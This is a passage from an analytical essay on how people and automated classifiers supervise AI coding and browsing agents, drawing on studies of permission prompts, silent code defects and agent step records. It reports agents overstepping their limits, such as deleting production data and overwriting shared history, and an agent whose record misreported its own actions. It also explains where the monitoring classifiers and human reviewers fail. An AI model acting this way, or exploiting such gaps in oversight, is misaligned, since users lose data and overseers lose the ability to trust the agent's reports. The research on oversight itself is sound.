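Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

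### One swapped prompt

To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

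The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
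| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With so many testers, chance matters little. The true catch rate for people like these in this setting is probably between 12% and 16%.

Most of the testers seem to have missed the dangerous command mainly because they could barely tell it from the others, presumably because they had not read it, rather than because their threshold for refusing was too strict. Ordinary Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts. A supervisor who refused harmless prompts that often and had the sensitivity of 2.5 from the earlier example would catch about 73% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only 13.6%, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.8 if they also refused 3% of harmless prompts. This estimate is rough because Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false alarms.

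A destructive command in the middle of ordinary coding work ought to surprise the person supervising the agent. Salerno and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 63.6% of 107 respondents said they look harder at unexpected requests. But people have to read a request to notice that it is unexpected, and 33.6% of respondents said they skim requests and 20.6% said they approve by default. The people in the engine-monitoring experiments also missed failures because they were looking elsewhere.

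### Tired testers or different testers

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. The obvious explanation is that people get tired, and Anthropic presents the result as a decline.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study did not measure the same person early and late. The 5% comes from testers who reached 50 prompts, and they may have been different from the start. Someone who clicks without reading gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one. Suppose a third of the testers are careful and catch 41% of dangerous commands, while the rest click quickly and catch 5%. Together they catch 17% early on. If only the quick ones reach 50 prompts, the later rate is 5%, although nobody has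 become less alert.

Selection could also hide part of a real decline, if the more conscientious testers kept going longer. A better experiment would give every tester at least 60 prompts and decide at random whether the dangerous one came fifth or fifty-fifth. Anthropic does not say that it did this.

Some real decline still seems likely. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Fifty harmless prompts may also bring on the prevalence effect by making dangerous ones seem rare. But even early in a session, testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so breaks that only restored that early performance would leave most of the problem in place.

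*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose attention shrinks with every question. In this model, asking about more actions can let more harm through, and the safest policy is to ask about only some of them. This result is calculated rather than observed in people, and it depends on how fast real supervisors tire, which Anthropic's comparison does not establish.

### Would people protect their own work better?

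The testers had little reason to be careful, because nobody's data was at risk and each refusal slowed down a job they presumably wanted to finish. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably read more closely, though this study doesn't show how much more closely.

Two features of the study, however, likely made its catch rate higher than it would be in real work. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Dangerous commands are also probably much rarer in most developers' daily work than one per session, so the prevalence effect should make real catch rates lower.

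Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the results also can't show how the catches are spread among supervisors. Perhaps one person in seven reads everything and catches nearly every dangerous command, or perhaps everybody reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could give the risky work to the careful readers only in the first case.

Human reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

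Yan's participants had an easier job because they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. These results suggest that people can review an agent's actions fairly well when the requests are few, readable and often deserve a refusal. A coding agent usually sends many prompts that are hard to read and rarely deserve a refusal.

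Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets customers leave its agent running for longer. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It also chose the dangerous commands and has not listed them, so outsiders can't check how closely they match the kinds of action the classifier is instructed to block. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe but notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

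Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. Higher stakes might double or triple the catch rate of someone clicking through prompts. The comparison does not cover a supervisor who reads every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) concedes that for such a person, handing approval to the classifier is arguably a step backwards.

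### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but grants that most of the commands are probably safe. If 99 prompts in 100 are harmless, a perfect supervisor would approve 99%. The automatic reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe was built to be cautious, yet it approved 99% of requests (713 of 720), a larger share than users do. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the approval rate alone about how carefully people read. The rate was 93% in March 2026, and the rise since then could mean that users became careless or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

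Claude Code can also write a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before it edits anything. By contrast with permission prompts, users reject 39% of these plans. An organisation might conclude that it should ask its supervisors for fewer and larger decisions. A plan gives them more information than a line of code, and it arrives while they are still thinking about the task.

But the gap doesn't show that people examine plans more closely. A plan contains many steps, and users may reject it over any one of them. If each step independently had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 39% of 16-step plans. Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. Anthropic's option is "No, keep planning", with room to say what to change, so many rejections are probably about taste or design. And a plan to tidy up a project may not include the command that later deletes the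 wrong folder.

Yan tested another kind of larger decision. Before the simulated day began, 35 people set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the overreach, about 20 percentage points less than people who were asked about every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Yan added some of these people after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

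A large decision made in advance therefore protects the supervisor only if it settles something. To test plans properly, researchers would show some people a dangerous step within a plan and others the same step in a single prompt, then compare how often each group stopped it.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual damage in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on). The rate for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity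 level Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its system flagged in each mode. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode. The system flags 1,000 manual sessions, and 63 of them contain serious harm. It flags 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they are longer, and 72 of them contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions.

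The users also chose their own mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes leaving auto mode when he works on live infrastructure so that he can check each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is more dangerous, even if the supervision is better. Some harmful commands in manual sessions may also never have produced a prompt, because many users have written rules that let commands through.

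The comparison is evidence against a strong claim for manual approval, since serious harm gets past manual approval in real projects. But it can't show that switching to auto mode would cut that harm by more than half.

### What is left for the supervisor

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits most project files without any check. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the permission prompts resume.

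This removes nearly all the questions. In the OpenAI example, the automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720 requests. The agent then found another way in four cases and asked a person in the other three. At ten seconds per answer, the supervisor's work falls from two hours to half a minute. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that with a similar check at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

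The supervisor still decides what the agent should do and where it must stop. The classifier treats instructions such as "don't push" (don't upload changes) as limits. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so a written rule that forbids the action is safer. Supervisors can also require a prompt for particular commands. Vorwerck reports that one manager at the health company Garner set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

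Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, despite the catch rate of 13.6%. The two are compatible because someone who switches to manual approval for a dozen commands on a customer database has few prompts and good reason to read them.

The cases that remain are probably harder than the average prompt. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which its agent had gone too far. It missed 17%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the agent treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues,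 2026) tested the classifier on requests that deliberately left an action's scope or risk unclear, and the classifier missed some of the actions that went too far.

The person who gave the instruction could have settled such a case in seconds, but nobody asks them when the classifier wrongly allows an action. The supervisor hears only about actions the classifier stops. By then they may have spent an hour on something else or be running several agents at once, so, like a robotaxi's remote assistant, they first have to work out what is going on.

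People may not be much help with the hardest cases anyway. In the tester study, they refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, 6 out of 116. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so people and the classifier may tend to miss the same commands. (If Anthropic used only a few different commands, a single deceptive one could also produce this pattern.)

Filtering out harmless requests does not seem to help people judge the rest either. In another version of Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 of the 11 legitimate actions and left the other actions for people to review, so 7 of the 10 remaining prompts were overreach. People blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw every action, although the prevalence effect suggests they should have caught more. Some may have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious,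 but Yan did not test this.

Supervisors who no longer have to click through permission prompts also give their agents more to do. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. In the tester study, people let through 910 dangerous commands, while the classifier let through 116, about an eighth as many. If a developer's agents attempted eight times as many dangerous actions under auto mode, about as many would get through as before. The developer could discover them only by checking the finished work.

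## Reviewing an agent's finished work: hidden defects, visible failures and step-by-step records

Developers who review an agent's finished work often begin by running its tests. A failed test shows that something is wrong, and often where. A silent defect is an error that no test, alarm or visible failure reveals, so a developer finds it only by checking the right thing unprompted. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people code with both kinds of error and recorded how they checked it. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one regular user of AI tools reported looking at little of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

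### Six short programs

Each participant had a coding agent write six short Python functions, for example to merge overlapping class times or work out what a member owes. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two functions were correct, two failed the built-in checks, and two passed the checks but contained a silent defect.

Participants could submit a function only after it passed the checks. When a check failed, a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reread the requirements or question the agent. They did three tasks, one of each kind, saw how well their solutions had performed, and then did three more.

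In round one, participants caught and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%). In round two they caught 18 of 35 (51%). Some defects were much harder to catch than others:

| Task | Silent defect | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Back-to-back classes became one | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Members who went to two classes appeared in only one | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | The first reading counted, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
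| Put a waiting list in order | A member's first listed request counted, not their earliest | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | "HIIT" and "hiit" became separate again after sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Work out what members owe | Refunds had no effect | 9 of 12 |

Participants' confidence hardly varied. Their average rating was between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on every task, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a silent defect. A manager who asks developers whether they are sure will therefore learn very little. This is partly because someone who has not noticed a defect has no particular reason to feel unsure. But participants knew that the checks were basic, and learning their round-one results lowered their average confidence only from 4.17 to 4.09.

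Programming skill seemed to matter more. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

These rates could be too high or too low for ordinary work. A third of the functions contained a silent defect, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Real projects are also much larger than a single function, which makes thorough checking harder. On the other hand, nothing depended on the code, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

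### The task after a visible failure

Overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after a visible failure, though a failed check surprises someone who expected working code and might make them examine the agent's next piece of work more closely. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after the visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the two. They suggest that a failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success is enough to undo this, but they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

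The samples are very small, with the 11 cases coming from six people and the 24 from twelve. Even if the cases were independent, the true rates could plausibly be from almost zero to 41% in the smaller group and from 29% to 71% in the larger one. If the smaller group had caught one more defect, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The 9% is also oddly low. If the extra care people take after a failure simply wore off, they should go back to catching about 39%, as they did before the failure. Instead, this group did far worse than people who had not yet had a failure in that round. Gradual learning can't easily explain this either. Under the delta rule from the engine-monitoring section, with a learning rate of 0.1, someone who thought the agent 87.5% reliable before a failure would regain only about a quarter of the lost trust after one success. Regaining all of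 it after one success would require a learning rate of around 0.9, which would mean people judge the agent almost entirely by its last task.

Different groups also met their silent defects in different tasks. The paper's counts suggest that the tasks came in a fixed order within each round, and in that case one can work out this breakdown from the published totals:

| Tasks with the silent defect | Caught before the round's visible failure | Caught straight after it | Caught one correct task later |
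|---|---|---|---|
| Class times, tags | 7 of 24 | – | – |
| Amounts owed, attendance | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | – |
| Machine status, waiting list | – | 8 of 12 | 1 of 11 |

(The middle column adds up to 13 rather than 12, because the overall rate of 40% implies one more catch than the two groups contain. The reported significance test also fits 13 of 24 better than 12.)

The bottom row supports the researchers. On the same two tasks, people who had just seen a visible failure caught 8 of 12 silent defects, while people who had done a correct task in between caught 1 of 11, so task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap. But in the middle row, people who had just seen a visible failure did no better than people who had not yet seen one in that round. The difference of two catches could easily be due to chance. Perhaps the six people in the smaller group were poor at finding defects.

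Even the "before" category is muddied, because by round two everyone had already seen a visible failure in round one, for some in the last task. A better experiment would give everyone the same silent defect and decide at random whether the task before it failed or went well.

The improvement between rounds is stronger evidence that an unpleasant surprise can help. It remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. One participant who had expected three good results and got two said this "made me think there might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Mackworth's clock-watchers also did better when he told them how they were doing. However, every participant saw their results, so the effect of seeing them can't be separated from the effect of practice.

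If the results were responsible, they gave participants a better reason to distrust the checks than the failed checks did. Participants learned from the results that they had themselves approved something wrong, while a failed check shows a developer that the agent made a mistake and the check caught it. Outside an experiment, developers rarely learn so quickly that they have approved a mistake.

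### Where the checking stopped

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The participant also had to notice that the balance was wrong and correct the code.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each case through these stages. The 43 misses break down like this:

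| Where the participant's checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most people did some checking of their own, but most of those who missed a defect did extra work that could not have revealed it. The researchers classified messages and tests by hand, so the exact counts depend on their judgement. A second researcher agreed with the first on 75% of a sample.

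Participants did extra checks in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but in round two those checks produced evidence of the defect more often (57% of cases, up from 42%). Participants also interpreted the evidence better, recognising the defect in 19 of the 20 cases where they had evidence of it, compared with 11 of 15 in round one. Telling people to "check more" would therefore not address the problem, since they were already checking in most cases.

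Some participants asked the agent to do the checking. One copied in the requirements and told it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood a requirement may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and they will all pass. The person still needs to know which requirements the tests cover. Another participant, who did this well, noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried mixing them, and found the defect.

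### What distinguished catches from misses

The researchers had also recorded typing, eye movements, heartbeat and breathing, hoping to find signs that someone was about to let a defect through.

| Measure | Defect caught | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of that time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| How thoroughly people thought they had checked (1–5) | 4.1 | 3.5 |
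| Confidence (1–5), round one | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Confidence (1–5), round two | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Times the eyes settled on a point, per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Heart and breathing measures | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

Time on task separated the two groups well, but some of the extra five minutes went to fixing the defect and testing the repair, which only those who found it had to do. Spending longer also didn't guarantee success. Participants spent more time on the class-times task, where only one person in 12 caught the defect, than on the billing task, where nine did.

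The pauses in typing are more informative. People who caught defects didn't type less per minute by the usual counts, but they paused for longer, presumably to read the code or think about what could go wrong. Software that treats activity as a sign of attention would therefore mistake these pauses for inattention.

The gaze results depended on which participants were compared. Across all participants, people's eyes settled less often when they caught a defect. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, their eyes settled more often in the task where they succeeded. The first result probably reflected differences between people. The heart and breathing measures mostly showed people growing calmer as they got used to the laboratory.

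The ratings of thoroughness had a similar weakness, because people who rated themselves highly were not necessarily more careful than people who gave themselves low ratings. Comparing each person's own ratings was more informative. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed one rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. They gave the rating afterwards, so finding the defect may have convinced some of them that they had been thorough.

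Participants filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire after every task, but the paper's main text gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it whether catching a silent defect felt like harder work than missing one. The scores would have been useful, because the difference in time is large enough to affect how much one person can review. A developer gets through five or six tasks an hour at 10.8 minutes each, and about ten at 5.8 minutes.

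### A record of every step

A developer can run a program to see what it does, but when an agent spends ten minutes on the web and returns with a price, its supervisor may have only the record of its steps to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well such records help people find errors in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser, describes each step in text and saves screenshots. All the participants worked at a large technology company, and most or all had used agents before.

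At first, participants used the unmodified agent, with three tasks running at once. The hardest was working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right figure. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price, and one of those two happened to be watching at the right moment.

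In another task, the agent recorded that it had put three items in an online shopping cart, but the cart contained two. The participant read the record, which gave no sign of the mistake, and believed it. The mistake was easy to see in the browser.

Most participants complained that the record was long and repetitive. Many looked only at the final answer, or checked the steps only if something in the answer seemed wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this rather defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it.

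The researchers then tried three shorter displays with finished answers. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written summary linked each statement to a screenshot. A checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task and listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest overall, at nearly nine minutes per answer against six and a half for the others. This is weak evidence for the checklist, because each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder.

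When participants explained why they had accepted wrong answers, they repeatedly wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One believed the result because the steps seemed logical. But a sensible sequence of steps can include a misread price, and an outline of the steps leaves out the detail that would show it. Hiding the process would not be a solution, because people also used it to catch errors, for instance when the agent had skipped a step.

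### Faster, more confident and no better at catching errors

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the plain record. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

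| | Plain record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

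The counts are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The miss rate was 46% with either display. Accuracy rose slightly only because people rejected two fewer right answers.

The change in confidence seems more worrying. With the plain record, people who accepted a wrong answer were less sure than people who accepted a right one (3.6 compared with 5.0), so an employer could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display, the two ratings were almost the same, so a reviewer's confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. The study was small, and the true effect on misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

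One likely cause is that the display made the agent's claims easier to find and read but didn't test them. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. A checklist from a separate program that checked the websites directly might have worked better, provided that it didn't make the same mistakes as the agent.

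Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This probably made the measured difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in daily use, when few people would repeat an agent's work to check it. As in the coding study, participants often checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### Reasons and uncertainty

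Older experiments with military simulations had more hopeful results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles with help from a planning agent, which recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative. The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of eight missions. Participants saw either the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasons (such as a vehicle's speed), or the plans with the reasons and a note of what was uncertain (such as how fog would affect speed).

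*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, gives the detailed results. The last column adds the sensitivity those results imply.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 0.8 |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
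| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 2.1 |

The miss rate fell from 45% to 19%. People also accepted more of the correct recommendations, so a general increase in suspicion does not explain the drop. Their NASA-TLX workload ratings did not rise and they took no longer to decide, so better supervision seems to have required no extra effort.

The 2018 review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites work by Helldin and colleagues in which information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but also slowed them down and increased their workload.

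Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. A third of its suggestions were wrong, and messages from a commander contained the information needed to reject them. People who saw the agent's reason, such as dense fog on the current route, accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion. A third group also saw how old the agent's information was, which removed most of the benefit. These participants had no way of telling whether a six-hour-old report was still true, and when unsure they apparently went along with the agent.

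In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave participants information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Reasons may help mainly when they supply information the supervisor lacks.

Bhaskara compared five research projects of this kind and found that giving reasons usually improved performance. Also giving predictions or uncertainty sometimes improved performance further, sometimes had no effect and sometimes reduced it. The projects are hard to compare because "high transparency" meant uncertainty in one, predicted outcomes in another and the age of a report in a third.

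### Less surprising, easier to check or more convincing

Explanations can make an agent less surprising. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. When the robot's display included the outcomes it predicted, people understood its reasons better and predicted its next actions better. The effects were modest, and adding information about the robot's uncertainty produced no further improvement.

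Fewer surprises can make errors harder to find. Several of Magentic-UI's users examined the steps only when something in the answer looked wrong. An explanation that makes a wrong answer look normal would remove the surprise that leads them to check. The same kind of explanation would save time when the agent does something odd but right. None of these studies measured both effects together.

An explanation seems to make errors easier to catch only when the supervisor can compare it with something the agent did not produce. Mercado's planning agent went wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which the supervisors had received separately. The reasons on the screen were also always accurate. A supervisor could therefore see that the agent had, say, chosen the fastest vehicle, remember that the commander wanted something else, and reject the plan. Magentic-UI's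 users seldom had a separate source unless they found one themselves, and the record sometimes repeated the agent's mistake.

A planning program of the kind Mercado used can display the factors that went into its calculation. An agent based on a language model writes its explanation as text, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research showing that such text may not match how the model reached its answer. In the shopping cart example, the record did not even match what the agent had done.

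Explanations can therefore have all three effects. When an explanation is the supervisor's only evidence, the most likely effect is to make the agent's work more convincing. This is an interpretation of experiments that differ in many ways. Mercado's participants faced simple choices between two plans and knew that the recommendation was often wrong, while Magentic-UI's users had to search through dozens of steps. Researchers could test the interpretation directly by giving people the same record with and without an independent source and counting the errors they catch.

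Some explanations do point the supervisor towards outside evidence. Participants in the Microsoft studies liked the lists of assumptions, and a few found errors with them. The person who asked the question can check a statement such as "Assumes you do not live in Washington state" at once, without reading the record. A display can also separate information that the agent looked for but did not find from information that contradicts the answer. Its users asked for this because an estimated price otherwise looks just like a real one.

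Supervisors can also prepare their own evidence before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers begin overseeing an agent before they write a prompt, when they set up what it may do, and continue while they plan the work with it. A developer could use that time to write down a few cases with known answers, such as a charge and an equal refund that should leave a balance of zero. The agent's explanation can't influence an answer the developer worked out beforehand. But writing these cases takes time, and they catch only the problems the developer thinks of. Eleven of the 12 people with the class-times task never caught the error with back-to-back classes, and someone who overlooks that case while reviewing the code may well overlook it beforehand too.

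## A working day with several AI tools: fatigue, errors and the loss of skill

People in the experiments on finished work reviewed an agent's output for an hour or two. Many supervisors now do this for much of the week. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, according to Anthropic, and office workers often use several AI tools on the same day. Research on the effects over weeks and months consists mostly of surveys, interviews and company records. It covers real jobs, but the researchers did not plant errors in the work, so we learn much more about how supervisors feel than about what they miss.

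### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, based on a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. The rate was 26% in marketing and 6% in legal departments, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*.

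According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the question asked whether people had ever had this kind of fatigue. Someone who had felt it once could answer yes, so the 14% doesn't show how many people feel it regularly. The question also named AI as the cause, so respondents had to judge whether AI or the rest of their job had tired them out.

Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, compared with having an agent complete administrative tasks. If that example is typical, the strain was associated with reading and judging, and agents left alone added little to it.

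People with brain fry also reported more mistakes, scoring 11% higher than other AI users on minor errors and 39% higher on major ones, according to Search Engine Journal. The scores come from questions about how often people make mistakes, so a 39% higher score doesn't mean 39% more errors. On a five-point scale, for example, an average of 2.1 is 40% higher than an average of 1.5. People also can't report errors they never noticed, and participants in the coding experiment were usually confident when they missed a silent defect.

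### Three tools and three agents

The survey's best-known result is that self-reported productivity rose from one AI tool to two, peaked at three and fell among people who used four or more. This peak may not be a limit on how many agents a person can supervise, although it is close to some of the limits that researchers found for drones and robots.

The number of AI tools a person uses can differ from the number of agents they supervise. Someone who uses a chatbot, a transcription service and an image generator has three tools but may have no agents, while a developer can run ten agents in a single tool such as Claude Code.

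The survey also compared different people at one point in time. To find a limit, researchers would have to vary how many tools the same people use, or assign the number at random. If AI suits some jobs badly, and people in those jobs keep trying new tools to find one that works, the group with four or more tools would report low productivity even though giving up a tool would help none of them. Overloaded people may also turn to more tools for relief. Axios reports that the workers most at risk were early adopters, and Bedard said their colleagues saw some of them as really high performers. They probably differed from other workers in workload and ambition too.

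Feeling unproductive is a poor guide to output, because ratings of effort often don't match performance. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people find heavy AI use exhausting, but weak evidence for any particular number.

People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower. Burnout is emotional exhaustion from chronic stress at work, whereas brain fry is mental fatigue, so one can fall while the other rises. An accountant who hands over data entry and spends the time checking an agent's forecasts might like the job more but still go home mentally tired. BCG similarly contrasts the relief from repetitive tasks with the intense mental oversight that AI requires. The 15% figure has the same weakness as the others, because people who can choose which tasks to hand over probably already had better jobs.

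### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors for a whole term on a statistics course at a German university, whose 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave them a questionnaire four times.

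The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they worked. But the repetition bothered them, and so did not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In fact, the researchers used the feedback only once, in week 9, to revise the assistant's instructions. Practice didn't make the tutors feel much more competent either. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's ratings of their own mastery improved.

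The tutors also had no exact standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed having criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Without a fixed definition of an error, no one can calculate a miss rate, and a tired supervisor can't easily tell carelessness from a change of opinion.

In week 9 the researchers also changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. Ratings of mastery then rose for seven of the eight tutors, who particularly liked the filter and the sharing. But the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered, and they rated the task as somewhat less tolerable towards the end of term, when their own courses were getting busier.

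The filter helped tutors choose the most stimulating conversations, but an assistant's errors may be just as common in dull ones. A random sample would be more boring to read, but tutors could judge the assistant better from it.

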